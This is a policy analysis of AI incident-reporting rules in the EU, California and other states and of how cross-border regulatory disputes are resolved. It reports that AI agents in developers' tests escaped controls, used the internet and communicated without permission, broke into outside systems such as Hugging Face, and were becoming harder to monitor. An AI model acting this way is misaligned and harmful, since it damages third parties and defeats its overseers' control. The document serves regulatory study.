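Regulators rely on companies to report incidents in places where foreign inspectors cannot go. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests by several Californian developers. The agents attacked European, Australian and American sites, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The laws that might apply differed on what a developer had to report, when and to whom.

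### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already required developers to report some incidents. The European reporting deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which providers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | All frontier developers, whatever their revenue |
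| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
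| Who receives the report | AI Office and national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Who else may see it | Foreign regulators, but only under a confidentiality agreement | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |

The European reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and the Californian period starts when the incident is discovered.

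Definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the deadlines. Suppose an AI agent copies a company's customer database and nobody is hurt. Under the European code, this could be a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days. In California, it would probably not be reportable, because most of the categories that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk.

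A Californian incident report can be very short. According to Goodwin (2025), it contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The text of the law on CounselStack allows the developer to amend the report later. The state does not have to release these reports under its public-records law. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the state will instead publish a yearly anonymised summary.

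Two more state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee those developers. Because the three state laws are so alike, one serious incident could soon require similar reports to three American states as well as one to Brussels.

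### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

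| Date in 2026 | What happened and who knew | Duty or voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission | No outside report known |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but on-call staff let the test continue | No outside report known |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident about its own systems, and later resumes testing | Might have started the European clock |
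| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week | None yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public and says it has informed the police, without knowing whose model was responsible | No AI law required this of a victim |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | Starts the European clock on the most lenient reading |
| By 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and, privately, the European Commission | Telling the Commission could satisfy the code, if it applied |
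| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Voluntary |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that agents also used four accounts on other services | Voluntary |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | Voluntary |

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their public disclosures.

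Whether OpenAI reported on time depends on when it became "aware". If that was 20 July, the five-day deadline was 25 July, and OpenAI met it if its briefing counted as a report. If it was 5 July, the deadline was 10 July, while the intrusion was still going on. OpenAI says that the people handling the July incident did not know about the agents' improvised message board or understand what it meant. That may be true, but counting only from when a company fully understands an incident would favour companies whose teams do not talk to each other, while counting from every odd alert would send regulators too many false alarms.

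Based on the same dates, California's deadline would have been 4 August if the incident had qualified, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if it had applied. Nobody died or was injured, so the only plausible Californian category is deception. This category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer designed the test to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents certainly got around its controls, but it is much harder to say whether they deceived anyone, or whether a hacking test was "designed" to elicit what they did.

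The European duty was uncertain too, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. One of the two models involved in the intrusion was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, but the main one was an internal research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. Experts therefore doubt that the Act applies, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But a Commission official told reporters that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market.

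The official's reading makes sense as policy, since a victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is for sale, but it is weaker as law when nobody has placed the model on the market. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55. As KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out, that article requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from developing models as well as from selling them. OpenAI was already such a provider because of its other models.

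### Cases that came to light later

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

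The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records without finding another case as serious, and disclosed the fourth incident in September. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten this kind of delay, and might even discourage a company from looking, so developers also need a duty to monitor their tests. Confidential reports alone would probably not have helped either, because Anthropic was responding to public news.

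In another case, a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The AI Act and SB 53 require developers to report incidents, but neither clearly covers an outside tester who sees the incident first.

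Meta and Google have published less. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025. A provider that hasn't signed the code must report serious incidents only "without undue delay" under the Act, whose own list of such incidents does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Two companies could therefore face different deadlines for the same kind of accident, or one might have no duty to report it.

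Some events fit no regulator's reporting categories. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web, this was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the European code. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a developer intended). That may not be enough, since the company had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it.

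### The Commission's questions and the American investigations

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Its enforcement unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent general requests to model providers in August, and on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents.

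The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

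The replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites anonymous sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

American officials mostly worked without incident reports:

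- Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, as Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August.
- Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports.
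- The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the whole industry, according to a Reuters report cited in Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*.
- California issued a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November.

California's suit relies on older laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). These laws do not require death or injury, so they are easier to use here than SB 53. The state seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), so the court order California wants, which would require OpenAI to change its practices, matters far more.

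KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September the legislators who wrote the three state laws called on AI companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development. They said the agreement should not replace action by governments.

### What overlap added

"The more regulators, the better," California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. The best evidence for this view comes from his own lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told the state's investigators about more than 80, as described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. Ten days earlier, the European Commission was still asking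 how many incidents there were. It could now compare OpenAI's answer with California's figure.

Officials in Brussels got that figure from a public court document, which is an unreliable way to share information. If California had settled privately, the number might have stayed in the state's files. SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those with whom the state may share incident reports, and the AI Act requires a confidentiality agreement before the Commission can send confidential information abroad. Officials can still discuss what is already public under both rules, but the details a regulator needs most are usually confidential.

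Victims' governments were in an even weaker position. The complaint mentions Australian government websites, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell the government of the country where the harm occurred, unless that country is in the EU. OpenAI did notify affected organisations directly, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the company disclosed unexpected activity on the websites of two US federal agencies. Such notices help the organisations that receive them but do not help a national regulator see that several organisations have the same problem.

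Regulators already have one shared source, the OECD's AI incident monitor, which tracks incidents reported in the news. Its entry on the first three Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is useful for counting and comparing known events. But the monitor cannot include incidents that companies have reported only in confidence.

### One report or several

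Staged reporting, already used in cybersecurity law, could avoid the argument over when a company becomes aware of an incident. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, important companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notice. If other member states are affected, the authority that received the report informs them. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have sent a brief warning on 6 July that agents had disrupted its internal systems, and corrected the details later.

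Hugging Face told the police without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI took until 20 July to make the connection. If both had reported to one office, it might have matched the reports by 16 July. Other affected services could then have checked their systems sooner, although the intrusion would still have happened.

Separate reports add up quickly. A developer that owed three-stage reports to Brussels, California, New York and Illinois on 80 incidents would have to file 960 documents, compared with 240 if the four accepted a common report. Duplication is already extensive in American cybersecurity, where the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already sets out how the company's safety practices fit several legal systems, so writing a common report should not be difficult.

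However, if regulators rely on a common report, they all miss whatever the developer leaves out, as with a shared test report. California got its higher figure from an investigation in which it asked its own questions. Regulators should therefore share the first notice and its corrections, but each should then investigate separately and decide whether its own law applies.

Under the international convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it, and each may send a representative to the investigation. An AI equivalent would require notifying the developer's government and the victims' governments at the same time. For the Australian websites, that would mean notifying both the Australian and US governments.

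Aviation also separates reporting mistakes from punishing them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar scheme would suit events like the wiki posts, which developers might otherwise not disclose for fear of a lawsuit. It would be far too lenient for break-ins at other companies, whose victims have a right to know and may have a claim for damages.

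A register of incidents would also be valuable to hackers, since it might describe unfixed weaknesses, so the shared part should leave out technical details and give only the dates, the countries affected, the kind of harm and the model involved. California has a partial legal basis for such a system, because SB 53 lets the state accept reports made under a designated federal standard in place of reports under its own. The state would probably need a new law to accept reports to the AI Office.

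Naming the model in incident reports would matter most in the imaginary case. After a 90-day training run, the Chinese developer has no duty under the AI Act to report incidents, and the American state laws would not cover its model either. If a wrong dose seriously harmed a child in the German hospital, EU medical-device law would require the French company to report it to the German authorities. That report might name only the French product, but if it also named the Chinese model and its version, a Spanish regulator investigating a different product built on the same model could find the German case.

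## How disputes are resolved

The Spanish and German regulators might read the same incident report and still disagree about whether the Chinese model is dangerous. EU law has procedures for settling such a disagreement, but there are none for a disagreement with the US or Chinese government. If those two governments give a company opposite orders, no court can tell it which one to obey.

### How European regulators overrule one another

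Data-protection authorities have the most experience of making decisions that bind one another. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities.

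Article 65 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives the Board one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, plus another month if the case is complex. If the Board cannot reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair breaks any tie. The national authorities may not decide the matter in the meantime. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision based on the Board's, so the procedure should take no more than about three and a half months.

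The disputes take far longer than the procedure for resolving them. In December 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp told people enough about its use of their data. It circulated a draft decision two years later, and other authorities objected. The Board ruled in July 2021 that WhatsApp had broken additional rules and that Ireland's proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million was too low. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

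WhatsApp sued the Board, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in December 2022, reasoning that the company could challenge only the final Irish decision, in a national court. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision left the Irish authority no discretion and so concerned WhatsApp directly. The General Court must now consider whether WhatsApp broke the law, more than seven years after the investigation began.

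*WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that WhatsApp called the Board an "unelected authority". Most regulators are unelected, but the company had a fair complaint because it could not directly challenge the body that had, in effect, raised its fine.

The EDPB's *Binding decision of the Board (Art. 65)* lists nine binding decisions between November 2020 and August 2023. Eight concerned draft decisions by the Irish data protection authority, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. One of the eight led to a €1.2 billion fine for Facebook. The Irish authority sued to annul parts of three of the decisions and lost in the General Court of the European Union (*Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*, 2025). Companies have also sued. The Board was a party to 15 cases before the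 EU courts in 2025, according to its annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026).

The Board made no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although national authorities completed 572 joint procedures in 2025 alone. According to Mondaq, the Board interprets this as growing consensus. But a lead authority that expects to lose a vote can also change its draft beforehand or avoid difficult cases, and the number of votes isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the possibility of a vote probably influences many more cases than the nine that reached one.

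### A national ban under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission decides disputes instead of the national authorities. Suppose the French company sells a system that decides which patients are eligible for publicly funded treatment, and the German authority finds that the system wrongly rejects children.

1. The authority orders the company to correct the system within a period of its choosing, up to 15 working days.
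2. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in Germany provisionally. It must notify the Commission and the other member states.
3. The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified, and every member state must take suitable measures of its own.
4. If someone objects, the Commission consults the German authority and the company. It must decide within six months of the German notification.
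5. If the Commission upholds the ban, the other member states must act on it. If it does not, Germany must lift the ban.

For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the three months become 30 days and the six months become 60 days.

German patients are protected from the second step onwards, while Spanish patients might have to wait six months. Spain could act sooner, but only after making its own finding. The procedure has not yet been used for high-risk systems, because the rules for them do not apply until December 2027. Medical devices such as the dosing system will generally follow a similar procedure under medical-device law.

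Giving the decision to the Commission avoids deadlock, but officials in Brussels who have not seen the harm can then overrule German officials who have. The Commission ought therefore to look at the German officials' evidence as well as the company's documents.

### Companies against regulators

A company challenges a German order in a German court, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. A company that challenges a Commission decision must sue in the General Court, normally within two months. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the company must show an arguable case and a risk of serious harm that money could not repair later. If the Commission fines a model provider under the AI Act, the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

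This review is thorough but slow. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that fine in 2024. An AI developer could release many generations of models in those fifteen years.

Companies have much less recourse against American export controls. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a company a licence, the company has 45 days to appeal to a senior official in the same department, whose decision is final. Companies cannot use this appeal to challenge a regulation or their inclusion on the Entity List. Congress also exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law American courts normally use to decide whether an agency acted reasonably.

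A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The textile maker Changji Esquel made the second argument after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing. The court found that the company probably could not show, as the law required, that BIS had violated a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute.

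The outcome can be different under ordinary review. The phone maker Xiaomi sued in 2021 after the Defense Department put it on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The judge was able to examine the department's evidence, found it thin, and suspended the measure within two months. The department later removed Xiaomi from the list.

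The standard in Esquel's case would also make it hard to challenge the November 2026 rule on renting out chips. WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave BIS all the authority the rule needs, but a challenger would have to show that the rule violates a clear prohibition. The Singaporean operator may have a better chance of changing the rule through the 60-day public comment period. BIS has to read the comments but does not have to agree with them.

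Narrow judicial review makes some sense when a decision rests on secret intelligence about a buyer, but it is much harder to defend when the question is whether a statute covers renting out computing power, because judges can answer that without seeing any secrets.

### Opposite orders from two states

When one state orders a company to do something that another forbids, courts have two main ways to ease the conflict. Under comity, a court may limit its own orders out of respect for another state's laws and interests. The foreign-compulsion defence excuses a company for what a foreign state forced it to do, usually on that state's own territory.

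Before ordering someone to produce documents from abroad, American courts consider how important and specific the request is, whether the documents originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get them, and which country's interests would suffer more. A weakness of this approach is that the court belongs to one of the two countries whose interests it is comparing.

Chinese companies have both won and lost such cases. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and in 2013 they won a jury verdict and a judgment of about $147 million. China's government told the courts that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate their prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges must consider such a statement respectfully but need not accept it. In 2021, an appeals court accepted the government's account of Chinese law and dismissed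 the case on grounds of comity.

In 2019, American courts fined three Chinese banks $50,000 each for every day they refused to give prosecutors records about a company suspected of financing North Korea's weapons programme. China said its law forbade the banks to hand over the records directly and offered to consider a request under a treaty on legal assistance, but the courts doubted that this would work. They probably took a harder line in this case mainly because of the national-security interest, which the United States would also invoke in a dispute about chips.

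### From Microsoft's Irish server to the CLOUD Act

Governments can also prevent conflicts by agreeing on rules in advance. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to provide them, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it, because Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month.

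The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. It also lets the United States make agreements with foreign governments that allow each side's investigators to send orders directly to the other side's companies. The United States made the first two agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia.

If the law of a country with such an agreement forbids disclosure, the company has 14 days to ask an American court to cancel or change the order, provided the customer is not American and does not live in the United States. The court then weighs both countries' interests using the factors listed in the Act.

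The Act would do little for the hypothetical case because China has no agreement with the United States, so a company caught between the two would have to rely on general comity. The Act also deals with criminal investigators' demands for data, whereas BIS is asking suppliers to check customers before a sale. Its history is still encouraging, because two governments exchanged access for safeguards after litigation had failed to produce an answer, although they were allies that trusted each other's courts.

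### Laws that forbid obedience

A blocking law forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cut off the phone lines of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions, and the bank sued. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that if the evidence suggested Telekom was obeying the sanctions, Telekom had to prove it had another reason. But the national court also had to consider whether keeping the customer would cost Telekom too much. The company's group earned about half its revenue in the United States. A blocking law may therefore not protect a customer when obeying it would be too expensive for the company.

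China has two sets of blocking rules. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* says the Commerce Ministry's 2021 rules focus on foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries. On 2 May 2026 the ministry used those rules to tell Chinese companies and citizens not to recognise or comply with American sanctions on five oil refiners, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

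The second set, State Council Decree 835 of April 2026, is broader. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* includes a full translation. The Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper, considering among other things whether the foreign state has an "appropriate connection" with the conduct. It may then announce that the measure is improper, which bars everyone from carrying it out or helping to do so. A Chinese company or citizen who must comply with the measure can apply for permission, but the decree sets no deadline for an answer.

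Chinese officials can inspect premises, copy documents and send a prohibition order to a particular company. Breaking that order can lead to fines, trade restrictions and limits on data transfers. If a Chinese company is harmed because another party obeyed a foreign measure, it can sue that party in a Chinese court. China can also put foreign companies that help carry out the measure on a "Malicious Entity List" and freeze their assets in China.

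The ministry's first two known findings, in May and August 2026, concerned EU investigations into foreign subsidies. One involved Nuctech, which makes security scanners. The other involved the online retailer JD.com's planned purchase of Ceconomy, a German retailer, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). In the August announcement, the ministry objected to demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information from inside China but, as CMS's *State Council Decree 835* points out, did not reject the EU's jurisdiction over the purchase. The ministry did not identify the demands it objected to, so a supplier asked for one invoice would have to guess whether it may send it.

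CMS found no public example of a prohibition order, a listing or an exemption under the decree. But China may extend the approach. A draft law published in August would bar Chinese companies from helping foreign anti-corruption investigations in China without official approval, according to Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026).

On 30 November three American government bodies warned companies that China could punish them for obeying American export controls. Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026) reproduces the warning, which advises companies to review their exposure. According to ABC Color's *Pekín tacha de "difamatoria" la advertencia de EE.UU. a sus empresas* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry replied that the decrees were defensive and that companies obeying Chinese law had nothing to worry about. That reassurance misses the problem,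 because obeying Chinese law may get a company into trouble elsewhere. The South China Morning Post reports that the European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised the decree's vague language and the wide discretion it gives officials.

### States against states

Governments can take a trade dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The complaining country asks for consultations, and if these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, it can ask for a panel of trade experts. The panel should report within six to nine months, though most take longer. Either side can then appeal on points of law. A country that loses must change the disputed measure, and if it does not, the winner can ask to impose trade restrictions of equivalent value. Companies cannot bring cases, and the WTO does not normally award anyone money for past losses.

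The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States blocked appointments, arguing that the body had exceeded its powers. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, which prevents the ruling from taking effect.

The European Union, China, Singapore and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The United States does not take part. In a case that bears on conflicting orders, the EU complained in 2022 after Chinese courts forbade some owners of telecommunications patents to sue in foreign courts. Arbitrators ruled largely in the EU's favour in July 2025, and China had agreed in advance to treat their decision as final.

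China complained to the WTO about American export controls on chips in December 2022. The United States answered that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO dispute settlement. The complaint appears never to have reached a panel.

In answer, the United States relies on an exception in the main WTO agreement on goods, which lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations". It argues that each country judges this for itself. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia about goods in transit. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the country's explanation was plausible, then ruled for Russia because an emergency plainly did exist. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence for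 tariffs on steel, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

Malaysia might have a better complaint than China. WTO rules generally forbid a country to treat one member's trade worse than another's, and the November rule gives the United Arab Emirates easier terms for importing chips than Malaysia. The United States would still invoke the security exception and could block the result. A long case would also upset the US government, which issues the licences Malaysian data centres need.

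The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. Malaysia and Singapore agreed in 2003 to let it decide who owned a small island between them, and both accepted the judgment in 2008. The United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given such consent.

### Companies against companies

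Suppose the operator disconnects the Chinese developer 60 days into its 90-day run, and the developer wants a refund for the last 30 days, which it has already paid for. At $2 an hour for each of 2,000 chips, that is $2.88 million. The rental contract probably sends such disputes to arbitrators, private judges whom the parties choose. Under the rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, a party can get an emergency arbitrator, who normally has 14 days to make an interim order. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions.

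The arbitrators could decide whether the contract allowed the operator to stop, who bears the loss, and whether the developer can retrieve its saved files. Confidentiality might be harder, because a contract typically lets the operator reveal customer information when "the law" requires it, and a tribunal would have to decide whether that law includes an American rule applied in Malaysia.

A tribunal can't grant an American export licence or excuse either side from a Chinese ban, because neither government agreed to the arbitration. Courts also refuse to enforce awards that violate their country's basic public rules. In *Eco Swiss*, arbitrators ordered the clothing company Benetton to pay more than $26 million for ending a licensing agreement early. The Court of Justice held in 1999 that a national court must annul an award that breaches EU competition law if it would annul one that breached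 its own country's fundamental rules. If a tribunal ordered the hospital to keep using an unsafe system, a German court would presumably annul that award too.

Arbitration is usually confidential, so if the French company and the developer settled privately over the wrong doses, the Spanish regulator might never learn of the fault. Their contract should therefore let both give regulators any evidence that emerges in the dispute.

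### The operator in the middle

Now suppose the operator needs an American licence to keep renting the 2,000 H100s to the developer, and its chip supplier wants to know who ultimately owns the developer. China's Ministry of Justice announces that these American checks are improper, so the developer may not answer. Malaysia also demands the operator's records, because the chips are on its territory.

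China has not made such an announcement, but it has taken steps towards one. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry asked the United States to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it did not.

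Malaysia's claim causes the least trouble. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the American rule, and that his ministry plans to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington has explained the requirements. Malaysia's planned disclosure law will cover only chips under American export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the ministry does not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers, and quotes an analyst who notes that most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. The operator can probably satisfy both Malaysia and the United States, but it cannot satisfy both the United States and China.

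| Dispute | Forum | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS refuses the operator a licence | Appeal within the Commerce Department | A licence | No ordinary review by a court |
| The operator thinks BIS lacks the power to make the rule | US federal court | Suspension of the rule | The operator must show a clear breach of the statute |
| The developer wants to name its owners | China's Ministry of Justice | Permission to answer | No deadline and no known example |
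| The operator disconnects the developer | Arbitration, probably in Singapore | Compensation and return of files | Cannot bind any government |
| The developer says the operator helped to enforce the American rule | Chinese court | Compensation and an order to stop | Hard to enforce if the operator has no assets in China |
| The operator objects to a Malaysian order | Malaysian court | Cancellation of the order | No effect on American or Chinese orders |
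| Malaysia, Singapore or China objects to the American rule | WTO | A change to the rule, or permission to retaliate | The security exception and the missing appeal body |
| The operator asks whether the American or the Chinese order prevails | None | Nothing | No court has authority over both governments |

The operator also has only 90 days after the rule takes effect to obtain a licence. Of the decision-makers in the table, only the emergency arbitrator is sure to act within that period. A WTO panel could not begin work for 60 days.

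The Chinese ban would do little to help the developer. The operator would still need a licence because the developer is openly Chinese, and the developer's silence would only prevent the operator from completing the application. The operator would probably obey whichever state could hurt it more, largely regardless of which had the stronger legal claim.

A similar conflict over accounting records did end in an agreement. American law required inspectors to examine the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, while China kept the auditors' papers from foreign officials. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove companies from the exchanges if inspectors could not see their auditors' work, which put about 200 Chinese companies at risk. The two governments reached a deal in August 2022. More than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, chose the files themselves and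 reported complete access. China had a lot to lose from refusing, and the inspectors wanted papers about companies that already published accounts. Those papers were much less sensitive than a military-grade model's customer list would be.

### A ladder for disputes

Governments could improve on this by agreeing to a series of steps, from a warning to a binding decision. Not every government would have to accept every step. The time limits below are illustrative, but the first three steps total 78 days and would fit within the operator's 90 days.

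| Step | What happens | Time limit | Would the United States and China accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A government planning to enforce an order abroad warns the other governments involved | 3 days | Probably, with an exception for secret investigations |
| Consultation | Officials try to narrow the order or find another source for the information | 30 days | Probably, if it does not commit them to a result |
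| Expert finding | Independent specialists establish agreed facts, such as who owns the customer and how many chips it uses | 45 days | Sometimes, if each side approves the experts |
| Interim measures | The company preserves its records and takes on no new work for the customer, and neither state punishes it | Up to 90 days | Only case by case |
| Binding decision | A tribunal decides which order gives way | 180 days | Not for national security |

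The first two steps require little that is new. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and Article 4 of Decree 835 mentions consultation as a way to settle competing claims to jurisdiction. Malaysia is already consulting the United States, but it has little left to bargain with after promising compliance in advance. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia's second finance minister expects the two sides to find common ground but also promises that Malaysia "will comply" with the relevant country's rules.

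Expert findings would be the most useful addition, because governments disagree about simple facts. The United States recently blacklisted three companies that it called Malaysian, and Malaysia answered that only two were. Johari has asked for shipping documents before he will accept that anyone illegally re-exported chips. Specialists could inspect the data centre with Malaysia's permission and tell American officials only what the dispute requires, for example that one customer uses 2,000 H100s and has its headquarters in China.

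Interim measures are harder to agree on because they delay the stronger side. The United States would worry that the developer could finish its training run during the pause. A workable version would let the developer save its files before stopping, and the operator would hold the rental fees until the dispute ended. That protects the American interest in the chips fairly well, and in return China would have to refrain from penalising the operator.

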